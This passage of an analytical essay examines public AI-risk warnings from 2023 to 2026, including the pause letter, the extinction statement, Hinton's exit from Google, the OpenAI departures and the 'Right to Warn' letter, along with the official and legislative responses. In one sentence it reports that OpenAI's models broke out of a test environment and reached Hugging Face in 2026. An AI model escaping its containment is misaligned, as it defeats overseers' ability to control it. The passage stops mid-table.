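The respondents were just as divided on remedies. Perilli didn't want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, whereas Koppel thought any system more powerful than GPT-4 was unsafe to develop. Every respondent agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, and none would have left its development entirely to the free market.

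The study has serious limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It was coursework and was not peer reviewed. About a quarter of the people contacted took part, and those 37 were roughly one in 900 of the names on the institute's website. The sample over-represents early signers, many of whom the institute had approached personally, and people from MIT. Much of the paper reports what "many" or "several" people thought without giving numbers. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was already clear that no pause was coming, so people who had hoped for one may have preferred to say they never expected it.

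The students also heard only from signers, so their study cannot show how readily unconcerned people sign. All 37 respondents were worried about something, which suggests that few people signed without concern. But people who signed as a favour or for publicity would probably have been less willing to spend half an hour explaining it to a student.

*Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter* (O'Callahan, 2023) was published on 3 April 2023, days after the letter appeared, so it is free of the hindsight problem. Robert O'Callahan, who worked for Google, wrote that he agreed with the text and would be delighted by a pause, but did not think it would happen. He took seriously the possibility that AI would destroy humanity, and thought that mass unemployment or malicious use would each justify slowing down. He denied wanting to help any company or create excitement about language models. He also answered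 the two objections he found strongest, that China would overtake the West and that better hardware and algorithms would accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capability afterwards. The list of signers does not distinguish O'Callahan, who accepted the institute's argument, from Vardi, who rejected most of it.

A signature on this letter was therefore evidence of concern about AI, usually about the speed of its development, but poor evidence that the signer agreed with the text or supported a moratorium. A missing signature was also hard to interpret. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google that May to warn about AI, had declined to sign because he thought people in China would not stop if people in America did (Fortune, 2023).

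### How officials answered

The first official response came within days. On 30 March General Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, warned a congressional subcommittee against pausing AI development, according to MeriTalk. That week UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, called on governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQs that UNESCO had used the letter to press governments to do so.

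The fullest answer came on 17 April, when twelve members of the European Parliament published their own open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). All twelve were working on the EU's AI Act, including the two who led the negotiations, and they came from five political groups, ranging from Greens to conservatives. They shared some of the signers' concerns and agreed that AI needed "significant political attention", but they rejected the "more alarmist statements" and did not support a pause. They undertook to write rules into the Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build products such as ChatGPT. They also asked President Joe Biden and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a world summit. Inquirer News' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control ‘very powerful’ AI* (2023)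 reported that Tegmark was "delighted" and said a main aim of the pause letter had been to bring regulation into mainstream conversation.

Two days later the letter came up in the US Senate, during an Armed Services Committee hearing on how the military could use AI (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Senator Mike Rounds described the proposed pause and asked the three witnesses about it, as *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense* recounts. All three opposed a pause, Defense Daily reported. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, said it was unclear how the United States would use the time. Rounds thought the greater risk was that competitors would "leap ahead", according to TechTarget.

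Signers also testified before the Senate. On 16 May the psychologist Gary Marcus appeared beside Altman before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, and Fortune (2023) described him as one of the experts who had called for the pause. But the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the session with the harm done when "technology outpaces regulation", citing disinformation and the misuse of personal data (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Bengio and Russell testified to the same subcommittee in July, together with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Bengio and Russell were leading AI researchers whom senators might well have invited even if they had not signed the letter.

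No laboratory announced a pause. Altman told the May hearing that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. That fit part of what the signers wanted, but he was describing OpenAI's schedule, not agreeing to a verifiable halt, and his statement did not bind anyone else. Reiner told the MIT students he believed companies had slowed down, but admitted it was impossible to know.

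### What would have happened without the letter

Much of this activity had begun before the letter. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act nearly two years earlier, and a parliamentary committee was already negotiating its position on the 108-page bill. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in the week before the twelve members replied, and the Biden administration was collecting public comments on how to hold AI systems to account. Officials are unlikely to have prepared all this in the three weeks after the letter.

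In their own explanation, the twelve members also emphasized the technology more than the letter. They wrote that public access to powerful AI and its rapid improvement had made them reconsider their work, and that they "took note" of the letter in that context. EU governments had already added provisions on general-purpose AI to their version of the bill in December 2022. The letter was therefore not the source of the idea, although the Act adopted in 2024 does place duties on the makers of general-purpose models. At most, the letter gave the members of Parliament a reason to commit themselves publicly and early.

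The letter probably prompted Nakasone's warning, Rounds's question and the twelve members' reply, because each responded to its proposal. It also seems to have made the subject easier to raise. Tegmark told Reuters that people had previously kept quiet for fear of seeming like "paranoid Luddites". This effect is plausible but hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which was also giving millions of people reasons to talk about AI.

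The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. It then listed a stronger draft of the EU law, congressional hearings and emergency meetings at the White House, all of which followed the letter, but gave no evidence that the letter had caused them. Marcus was harsher in the same document, complaining of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and no new laws. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known and see how people responded. The letter succeeded by that standard, although many of the experts' fears were not the ones the institute had emphasised.

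By late 2025 the institute had gone beyond asking for a pause. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Part of the 2023 argument has since gained support inside the industry. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up (McKay, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*). McKay doubted that any of the three steps Amodei proposed would slow progress much on its own. Amodei said he had become convinced over the previous few months, so the 2023 letter probably didn't persuade him.

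The letter reached the second step (a meeting or hearing) on the four-step scale of official response, because senators took evidence on its proposal. Every witness they asked rejected the proposal. The European members' promise of new rules comes close to the third step, but the promise concerned an existing bill, and the members gave the technology itself as their main reason.

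## The May 2023 extinction statement and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, though none of them had signed the much longer pause letter two months earlier.

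Geoffrey Hinton also signed the statement. Four weeks earlier he had left Google, where he was a vice president, and had begun warning the public about the technology he helped to create. Because he left Google and signed the statement within a month, it is hard to separate their effects.

### One sentence and no demands

The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge means that people share a worry and know that others share it. Two colleagues may each fear AI but keep quiet because each expects the other to laugh. Seeing a public list of names can lead them to speak up.

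In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, said he kept the text short so that people who disagreed about the dangers or the remedies could still sign it. He said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

Some signers of the longer pause letter rejected most of what it said. The extinction statement is a single sentence, which leaves less to reject, so a signature on it is better evidence that the signer agreed with the text. But it gives no probability, date or account of how AI would cause extinction, so a researcher who puts the chance at 1 percent and another who puts it at 50 percent could both sign. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped push for the statement, told O'Brien of the Associated Press that he was not "wedded to some particular kind of risk". Yoshua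 Bengio, another prominent signer, said his main concerns were disinformation, cyberattacks and the destabilising of democracies (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*).

More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, and Time later put the number above 500. The signers included Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists executives from Microsoft and Google, professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, signed too. The organisation confirmed each signature by email or personal contact to keep out false names, which had embarrassed the pause letter's organisers.

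Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft conspicuously did not sign, as The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* noted, and neither did any of Meta's leaders.

### The order of asking

In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, Hendrycks later explained how he collected the names. He first asked people who would sign without any of their friends, then those who needed to see two or three friends on the list, then those who needed seven. This took about a month. He thought that if he had emailed everyone at once, the effort "would have completely failed".

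If he was right, the length of the list depended on his method as well as on how worried people were. A hundred gravely concerned researchers would produce no signatures if each would sign only after someone else had. Adding one person willing to go first might lead all hundred to sign, without changing anyone's opinion.

The signatures were therefore far from independent, and the list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. But the reluctance Hendrycks met is evidence that signing without others felt risky. Krueger told O'Brien that people used to mock him for worrying about extinction. The first signers took most of that risk, so their signatures are better evidence of concern than the later ones. The published list doesn't show the order in which people signed, and Hendrycks declined to say who had held out. Roose reported that Hinton was among the first to see the text.

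### When a company head signs and goes on building

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the May 2023 statement warning of a risk of extinction from AI, and continued to build the technology.

Many observers saw the chief executives' signatures as an admission against interest. American courts allow some second-hand statements as evidence for a similar reason, because people seldom say things that could harm them unless they believe them. A chief executive normally plays down a product's dangers. One who lists them alongside nuclear war may invite regulation, frighten customers and provide evidence for later lawsuits.

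Others thought signing required no sacrifice. The statement did not require the three men to do anything, and their companies could keep training models. It also suited policies that Altman was already promoting. He had told a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier that AI needed regulation, and a week before the statement he and two colleagues had proposed an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy, Roose reported. Some critics called such warnings marketing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023).

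The disagreement is about what an unconcerned chief executive would have done. The pause letter offers one comparison. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected its request, which would have interrupted their work, and several of them then signed the extinction statement, which contained no request. This suggests that they will express concern as long as doing so requires nothing of them. It is weak evidence against their sincerity, though, because a person can fear extinction and still think a six-month pause pointless. Hinton also refused to sign the pause letter, and few people doubt that he is worried.

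Pichai, Nadella and Meta's leaders did not sign, which suggests that signing was not just free advertising, since they should then have wanted it as much as Altman did. Their companies sell office software and advertising, so they may have had more customers to alarm, or they may have disagreed with the statement. Either way, some heads of large AI developers preferred not to sign, so a signature did distinguish between them to some extent. Suppose a gravely concerned company head would sign with probability 0.9 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.4. An observer who began with a 0.30 probability that a particular head was gravely concerned should raise it to 0.49 after seeing that person sign, a real increase that still leaves the odds about even.

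Signing did later have a downside for the companies' leaders. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* reported that in April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the companies' fiercest opponents, pointed to the statement and the three chief executives' names on it while complaining that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* reported that he wrote to company heads that August, reminding them of their earlier statements that they would stop or pause if AI became too hard to control. Still, a downside is evidence of a signer's beliefs only if the signer expected it, and in May 2023 the signers can't have given much weight to a letter a senator would send three years later.

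### Why Hinton left

The New York Times reported Hinton's departure on 1 May 2023. He told the newspaper that he worried about misuse of AI, and argued that researchers should slow its development until they understood the risks better, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023). That same day, he corrected the report's suggestion that he had left to criticise Google. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that the company had "acted very responsibly". Hypebeast's *Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduced the message.

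Hinton's resignation was an unusual kind of protest. He gave his judgement about where the whole field was heading, which anyone who knew the published research could argue with. He did not accuse Google of anything or disclose anything about its unreleased models.

Hinton was 75. He said that his age had played a part in his decision and that it was time to retire, according to Electronic Specifier's *Dr Geoffrey Hinton warns of AI dangers as he quits Google*. He gave up a senior post as vice president and engineering fellow, as *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* notes, and presumably a large salary. But he was giving up only the last few years of his career. He didn't need another job in the industry, and he remained a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto.

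Hinton's departure is weak evidence of concern, because people of 75 often retire. Suppose a gravely concerned researcher of that age has a 30 percent chance of leaving in a given year and an unconcerned one has a 20 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise the estimated probability that he was gravely concerned from 0.30 to only 0.39. His remarks as he left are much stronger evidence. He told interviewers that part of him regretted his life's work. A scientist who wanted a comfortable retirement had good reason to let people keep admiring that work, and giving up that admiration was probably a greater sacrifice than giving up the salary. However, he could have made that sacrifice without resigning.

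### Attention without much sacrifice

News of his departure spread well beyond the technology press. The BBC interviewed him, and the German broadcaster DW and the streetwear magazine Hypebeast both covered the story. The next day, an Associated Press article in TribLive, *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023), noted that Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger had all been warning about AI, but that researchers inside the field were attracting particular attention.

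Hinton gave up little by resigning, so his standing in the field explains the response better than any sacrifice does. He helped to popularise backpropagation, which engineers use to train nearly all modern neural networks, and the Center for AI Safety's press release described him and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists. Journalists introduced him as the "godfather of AI" and seldom discussed his pay.

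Bengio is a useful comparison because he had won the same prize as Hinton, shared broadly the same fears and also signed the May statement, but he was a university professor and did not resign from a company. On 3 May he told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, in a report carried by Fortune (2023). The US Senate invited him to testify in July, so a researcher of his rank evidently didn't need to resign to be heard by legislators.

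The way officials have introduced Hinton supports the same explanation. When he testified to a Canadian Senate committee in February 2026, the chair cited his 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, his work on neural networks and his nickname, but not his departure from Google (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). One senator, a physician, said she had first heard of him through his 2016 forecast about radiologists. Hinton replied that the forecast "didn't come to pass" and that radiologists now work with AI, which hospitals use to interpret more images. He kept his reputation despite a prominent mistake about the effects of his own technology, which is a reason to judge his accuracy separately from his standing.

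These introductions came after the Nobel Prize, so Hinton's standing alone would have had less effect in 2023 than they suggest. His standing also can't explain the timing, since he had been eminent for decades but his warnings became world news in the week he resigned. The resignation gave journalists an event to report, and it removed a reason to discount what he said, because listeners no longer had to wonder whether he was protecting his employer. Resigning can make people more credible even if they give up almost nothing by leaving, because it changes what they stand to gain from speaking.

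One person's case is not enough to determine how much each of these factors contributed, but it shows that a departure can draw attention without a large sacrifice.

### What the public made of the statement

Three days after the statement appeared, Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, began surveying Americans about it. They recruited 2,503 adults through the online panel Prolific on 2 and 3 June 2023 and kept the 2,407 who completed the survey and passed its attention checks. Because people on such panels differ from the US population, Elsey and Moss used a statistical model to adjust the answers for age, sex, race, income, education, political party and state.

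| Response to the statement, June 2023 | Agreement question | Support question |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 59% | 58% |
| Neutral | 12% | 18% |
| Against | 26% | 22% |

Elsey and Moss cautioned that people who agree with the statement may not support any particular policy. Agreeing was easy because respondents did not have to say what they would give up to make AI a priority.

They also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 percent, but a minority of very high answers raised it. Half the population would answer about 15 percent or less, the most common answer was about 1 percent, and 13 percent of people would choose exactly zero. Answers depended heavily on the form of the question. In an earlier survey that offered verbal options instead of numbers, 66 percent called extinction from AI "not at all likely".

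Their question about everyday worry is the most informative because they had also asked it in mid-April, before Hinton left Google and before the statement came out. In June, an estimated 68 percent of American adults worried about the effects of AI "only a little bit" or not at all. Since April, the share who said "not at all" had fallen from 27 to 24 percent, and the share who worried "a fair amount" had risen from 21 to 24 percent. A randomly chosen adult in June had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than one chosen in April, where 50 percent would mean no change. Both warnings were heavily reported, but the difference between the two surveys was small enough to be noise.

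Rethink Priorities later examined why some people had disagreed with the statement. They most often said that other problems deserved priority, and many of them thought other threats were more imminent. About 23 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and about 9 percent expected people to keep AI under control. A later British poll by Rethink Priorities found that AI risk was more than a niche concern, but that the public worried about it much less than about nuclear weapons or climate change. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025) argues from similar evidence that warning people directly about extinction is unlikely to build a movement that demands action.

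Politicians who responded to the statement in 2023 were probably not giving in to a frightened public, because most voters agreed with it but few were very worried.

### Sunak, von der Leyen and Bletchley

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promptly shared the statement on Twitter, writing that the government was "looking very carefully at this", and told broadcasters that he wanted people to feel reassured, STV News reported. His government did not change the policy it had chosen in March, which was to rely on existing regulators and avoid new AI laws. The day after the statement, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) described the government's approach as "keenly light touch".

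Sunak had also heard the warning already. On 24 May, six days before the statement, he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in person. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three men had already signed or were about to sign the statement, which Hendrycks was then circulating. Sunak could learn little from it that they could not have told him at the meeting. The same record mentions a government taskforce on AI with £100 million of initial funding, so the statement cannot have prompted that funding.

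The statement gave Sunak something to quote. In June he opened London Tech Week alongside Hassabis. Asked whether he believed in an existential risk, he spoke of risks that some people would place "alongside things like pandemics or nuclear war", as The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reported. On 26 October, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Sunak (2023) read out the whole statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He immediately added that nobody needed to lose sleep over extinction from AI and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a duty to act when "so many of the biggest developers" gave such warnings, treating the company heads' signatures as an admission against interest.

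He then announced the AI Safety Institute, a public body to test new models, and proposed an international panel of experts to report on the science. He said he would not rush to regulate. He had other grounds for these decisions, including a risk assessment by the intelligence services that the government published the same day.

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had quoted the statement six weeks before him, in her annual speech of 13 September, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. She used it to support a similar proposal, a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts modelled on the UN's climate panel, as ANSA (2023) reported. She also urged the EU to adopt its AI Act quickly. Negotiators were already working on the final text and had scheduled their next meeting for 2 October, according to Mangin of Agence Europe, so the statement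 had no visible influence on the Act. France and Canada had already proposed a climate-style panel for AI in 2018.

Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak pressed other governments before the Bletchley summit to acknowledge that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded. On 1 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration does not mention extinction and is not binding. Governments at the summit also backed a scientific report on AI safety, with Bengio as chair.

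The quotations can fairly be credited to the statement. It probably also helped Sunak and von der Leyen present extinction as a respectable subject, which was one of Hendrycks's aims. The summit and the institute are harder to credit to it, because Sunak was already funding AI safety work and discussing existential threats with the same three executives. He might well have created both without the statement.

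### Officials who consulted Hinton

Officials have treated Hinton more as a general adviser than as someone who issued a particular warning. In May 2024 he told the BBC that "people in Downing Street" had consulted him and that he had recommended a universal basic income, a fixed payment to every citizen, because he expected AI to eliminate many routine jobs. Mezha (2024) and TechSpot reported the remark. Sunak's government lost office that July without adopting the idea, which was unrelated to extinction.

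In November 2025 Hinton appeared with Sanders at Georgetown University in Washington, where they discussed unemployment and the lack of regulation (Combs, 2025, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*). Three months later he told the Canadian Senate committee that nobody knew how to keep control of systems more intelligent than people, and asked for more research on the problem. He also wanted companies to test chatbots thoroughly before release and publish the results. Asked which governments were leading on regulation, he called the Bletchley meeting good, noted that Sunak had then decided against regulating, and praised the research group Britain had set up instead.

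Sanders also chose Hinton as one of three speakers for a private briefing of senators from both parties, planned for 16 September 2026. But The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* explained that the briefing was a response to a series of incidents that summer, including one in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and reached the AI company Hugging Face. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise attributed Congress's interest that autumn to cyberattacks by AI systems.

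Sanders has also introduced two AI bills, but neither can be traced to Hinton's resignation in 2023. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* announced one in March 2026, four months after the Georgetown event, to pause AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Hinton may have influenced that bill, but Sanders also objected to billionaires reshaping the economy, a cause he had taken up long before he met Hinton. Common Dreams described his September bill to ban superintelligent AI as a response to security lapses at the companies.

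The statement reached at least the first step of the four-step scale, public mention, and did so at an unusually high level, since Prime Minister Sunak and the president of the European Commission both quoted it in major speeches. It also reached the second step if the Bletchley summit counts. Sunak cited the statement when he explained why governments had to act, although he had other reasons to convene them. Hinton's warnings clearly reached the second step, because legislators took evidence from him. However, the officials who invited him were interested in his scientific work, and leaving Google mainly freed him to accept.

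## The 2024 departures from OpenAI and the "Right to Warn" letter

Hinton praised Google when he left. A year later, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned because he no longer trusted the company. He refused to sign its exit contract, although he believed refusing would cost his family most of its wealth. OpenAI dropped the contract's harshest terms within a week of the first press report, and legislators in Washington and California later took up the same problem.

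### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 to forecast AI progress. He told the New York Times that by 2024 he saw a 50 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program able to do anything a person can, would arrive by 2027, and a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He also said that he had urged Sam Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but little had changed. In April 2024 he quit, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

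OpenAI's exit contract barred former employees from ever criticising the company or even mentioning that the contract existed, according to a Vox report that Futurism quoted. Those who did not sign within 60 days could lose their vested shares. Companies that want departing employees to stay silent more often offer them extra money.

Kokotajlo told the New York Times that his vested shares were worth roughly $1.7 million, while TIME put the figure at about $2 million. On the forum LessWrong, he estimated that the shares made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. If $1.7 million was 85 percent, the family would have had about $300,000 left without them. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't sure yet what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". Even after refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted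 when he joined.

A year later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he might have signed. He had discussed the decision with his wife and friends and taken legal advice. One powerful argument for signing was that he could criticise the company anyway, because it would never dare to sue him. Some of his friends had signed on their last day without reading far enough to find the clause. He had been afraid of accidentally breaking the law and, looking back, thought he had been more afraid than necessary.

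### OpenAI's reversal

Vox published its first report on the contracts on 17 May 2024, and Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back vested shares and that he had not known its exit papers threatened to. Vox then published company documents that made it hard to believe he had not known. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled employees' shares, and those papers contained the threat.

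The documents also showed how OpenAI could pressure people without cancelling any shares. Because it was a private company, employees could generally sell their shares only when it arranged a sale. When one departing employee declined the first contract and sought legal advice, OpenAI told him that people who didn't sign could not take part in future sales.

NBC Los Angeles reported that on 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore kept his shares. The company also released most former employees from the ban on criticism. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported an exception for agreements that bound both sides. Kokotajlo had expected a small news story and some sympathy from people who work on AI safety, and OpenAI employees'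 open support surprised him.

### What the refusal revealed

Kokotajlo's refusal is just as informative even though OpenAI later reversed its policy, because its value as evidence depends on the loss he expected. Before the reversal, he wrote of "the equity I gave up", which is good evidence that he thought the shares were gone. Even if he had thought there was only a one-in-four chance of losing them, refusing would have had an expected cost of $425,000. A colleague with no wish to criticise OpenAI had no reason to take that risk.

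He also explained why the money mattered less to him than it might to others. He expected superintelligent AI to transform the world, probably by the end of the decade, and had asked himself what he would rather have when it was over. If he saw an even chance that money would soon stop mattering, the shares would have been worth about $850,000 to him, compared with $1.7 million to a colleague who expected life to go on as before. Spence's model requires this difference in cost. Kokotajlo added that two years at OpenAI had left his family with plenty of money, which makes the sacrifice smaller, but an unconcerned colleague with the same savings would still have signed to keep the shares.

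His refusal showed only that he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI, which someone with a grievance about pay might also want. His forecasts and his email to his team connect the refusal to the dangers of AI.

An observer would learn much less from the same refusal today. OpenAI has promised to leave vested shares alone, so a person who refuses such a contract there should lose nothing, and anyone considering it can see that refusing made Kokotajlo well known. Simeon_c had proposed that people who fund AI safety work repay part of Kokotajlo's loss, to encourage others. If departing employees could count on repayment, more of them would probably speak, but refusing would no longer show which of them were worried.

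Another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, may have lost more. As Kokotajlo understood it, Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI for less than a year, so none of his shares had vested, and the company offered to let them vest if he signed. He refused and apparently never received them. OpenAI had fired him, and he said this happened after he shared a memo with the board about the company's poor security. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, cautioned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

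### Leike and Sutskever

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in mid-May, days before Vox's first report. They had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its computing power over four years, but dissolved the team as they left.

Leike wrote on 17 May that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time before they reached a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, to continue the same kind of research.

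Leike's new job at Anthropic makes his resignation weaker evidence of concern, since he may have lost little by moving, and criticism of OpenAI could only help Anthropic. But his complaint was about OpenAI in particular, so moving to a company with a more cautious reputation is consistent with it. He also criticized OpenAI six days before it released its former staff from the ban on criticism, so he may have believed his vested shares were at risk.

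Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. In his farewell message, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". He stated no concern, so his departure was not a costly refusal, even if he had private concerns. His praise is weak evidence that he was content, because OpenAI's terms still penalized criticism. In June 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

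Zvi, in *OpenAI*, reproduced a list of seven safety researchers who had left within six months. According to Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks were gone. Those totals include people whom OpenAI had fired and people who never explained why they left, so they are weaker evidence of concern than Kokotajlo's and Leike's own statements.

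### Thirteen signatures

On 4 June 2024 a group of current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signers named dangers ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. They argued that AI companies know far more about these risks than they have to disclose, and that confidentiality agreements stop the few people who could tell the public. They asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

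1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation against critics through their vested pay.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

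Thirteen people signed the letter, six of them anonymously. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Eight had left their companies. Of the five who still worked there, only Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave his name. The other four worked at OpenAI and, according to Kokotajlo, stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge.

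The "Right to Warn" letter had far fewer signers than the pause letter, which had more than 30,000. Its weight came largely from signers who had already resigned, because they had worked inside the companies and seen the contracts. One of them, Kokotajlo, had refused to sign such a contract, expecting to lose money as a result. Signing the letter carried little risk for former OpenAI staff by then, because the company had released most of them from the ban on criticism twelve days earlier. OpenAI had also granted much of the letter's first request before it was published. Leike and Sutskever did not sign, but the New York Times reported that their exits had spurred other former employees to speak out.

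Critics had more reason to question why the signers believed what they wrote than whether they believed it. Some signers had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose opponents accuse it of promoting doomsday scenarios, so their judgements may not have been independent. OpenAI did not question their motives. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record, welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. The letter described no specific incident at any company, which is unsurprising because the signers were complaining that they could not disclose such things.

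### From exit papers to legislation

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that unnamed whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for reporting. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports, so the SEC could assess the complaint without deciding whether AI is dangerous.

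On 22 July five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements and whether it would remove other terms that could penalise employees for speaking out. They also asked whether it would keep the promise it made when it set up Leike and Sutskever's team, to spend 20 percent of its computing power on safety research. In early August Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record of defending whistleblowers, asked the company for evidence that it had stopped silencing its staff. Altman announced that week that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees.

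William Saunders, who had left OpenAI in February 2024 and signed the June letter, testified on 17 September at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives". He said he had resigned because he lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI. He also said its security was so weak for long periods that he or hundreds of other engineers could have stolen its most advanced models. Senators invited Saunders for what he had seen at OpenAI, whereas they had wanted to hear from Hinton because of his scientific work.

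Grassley, Schatz and four other senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025. It would bar employers from punishing people who report AI security weaknesses or violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). Grassley's office, in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, gave AI companies' "restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements" as the reason for the bill. That phrase closely describes OpenAI's exit papers, although the bill covers the whole industry and names no company.

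Twenty-two groups have since written in support of the bill, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office. But by June 2026 the Senate had not acted on it since sending it to a committee the day it was introduced, and the law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker, updated on 3 August, did not list it among enacted laws. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

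California did pass a law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill grants everything the thirteen signers asked for.

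| Request in the letter | California's SB 53 | Federal bill (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|
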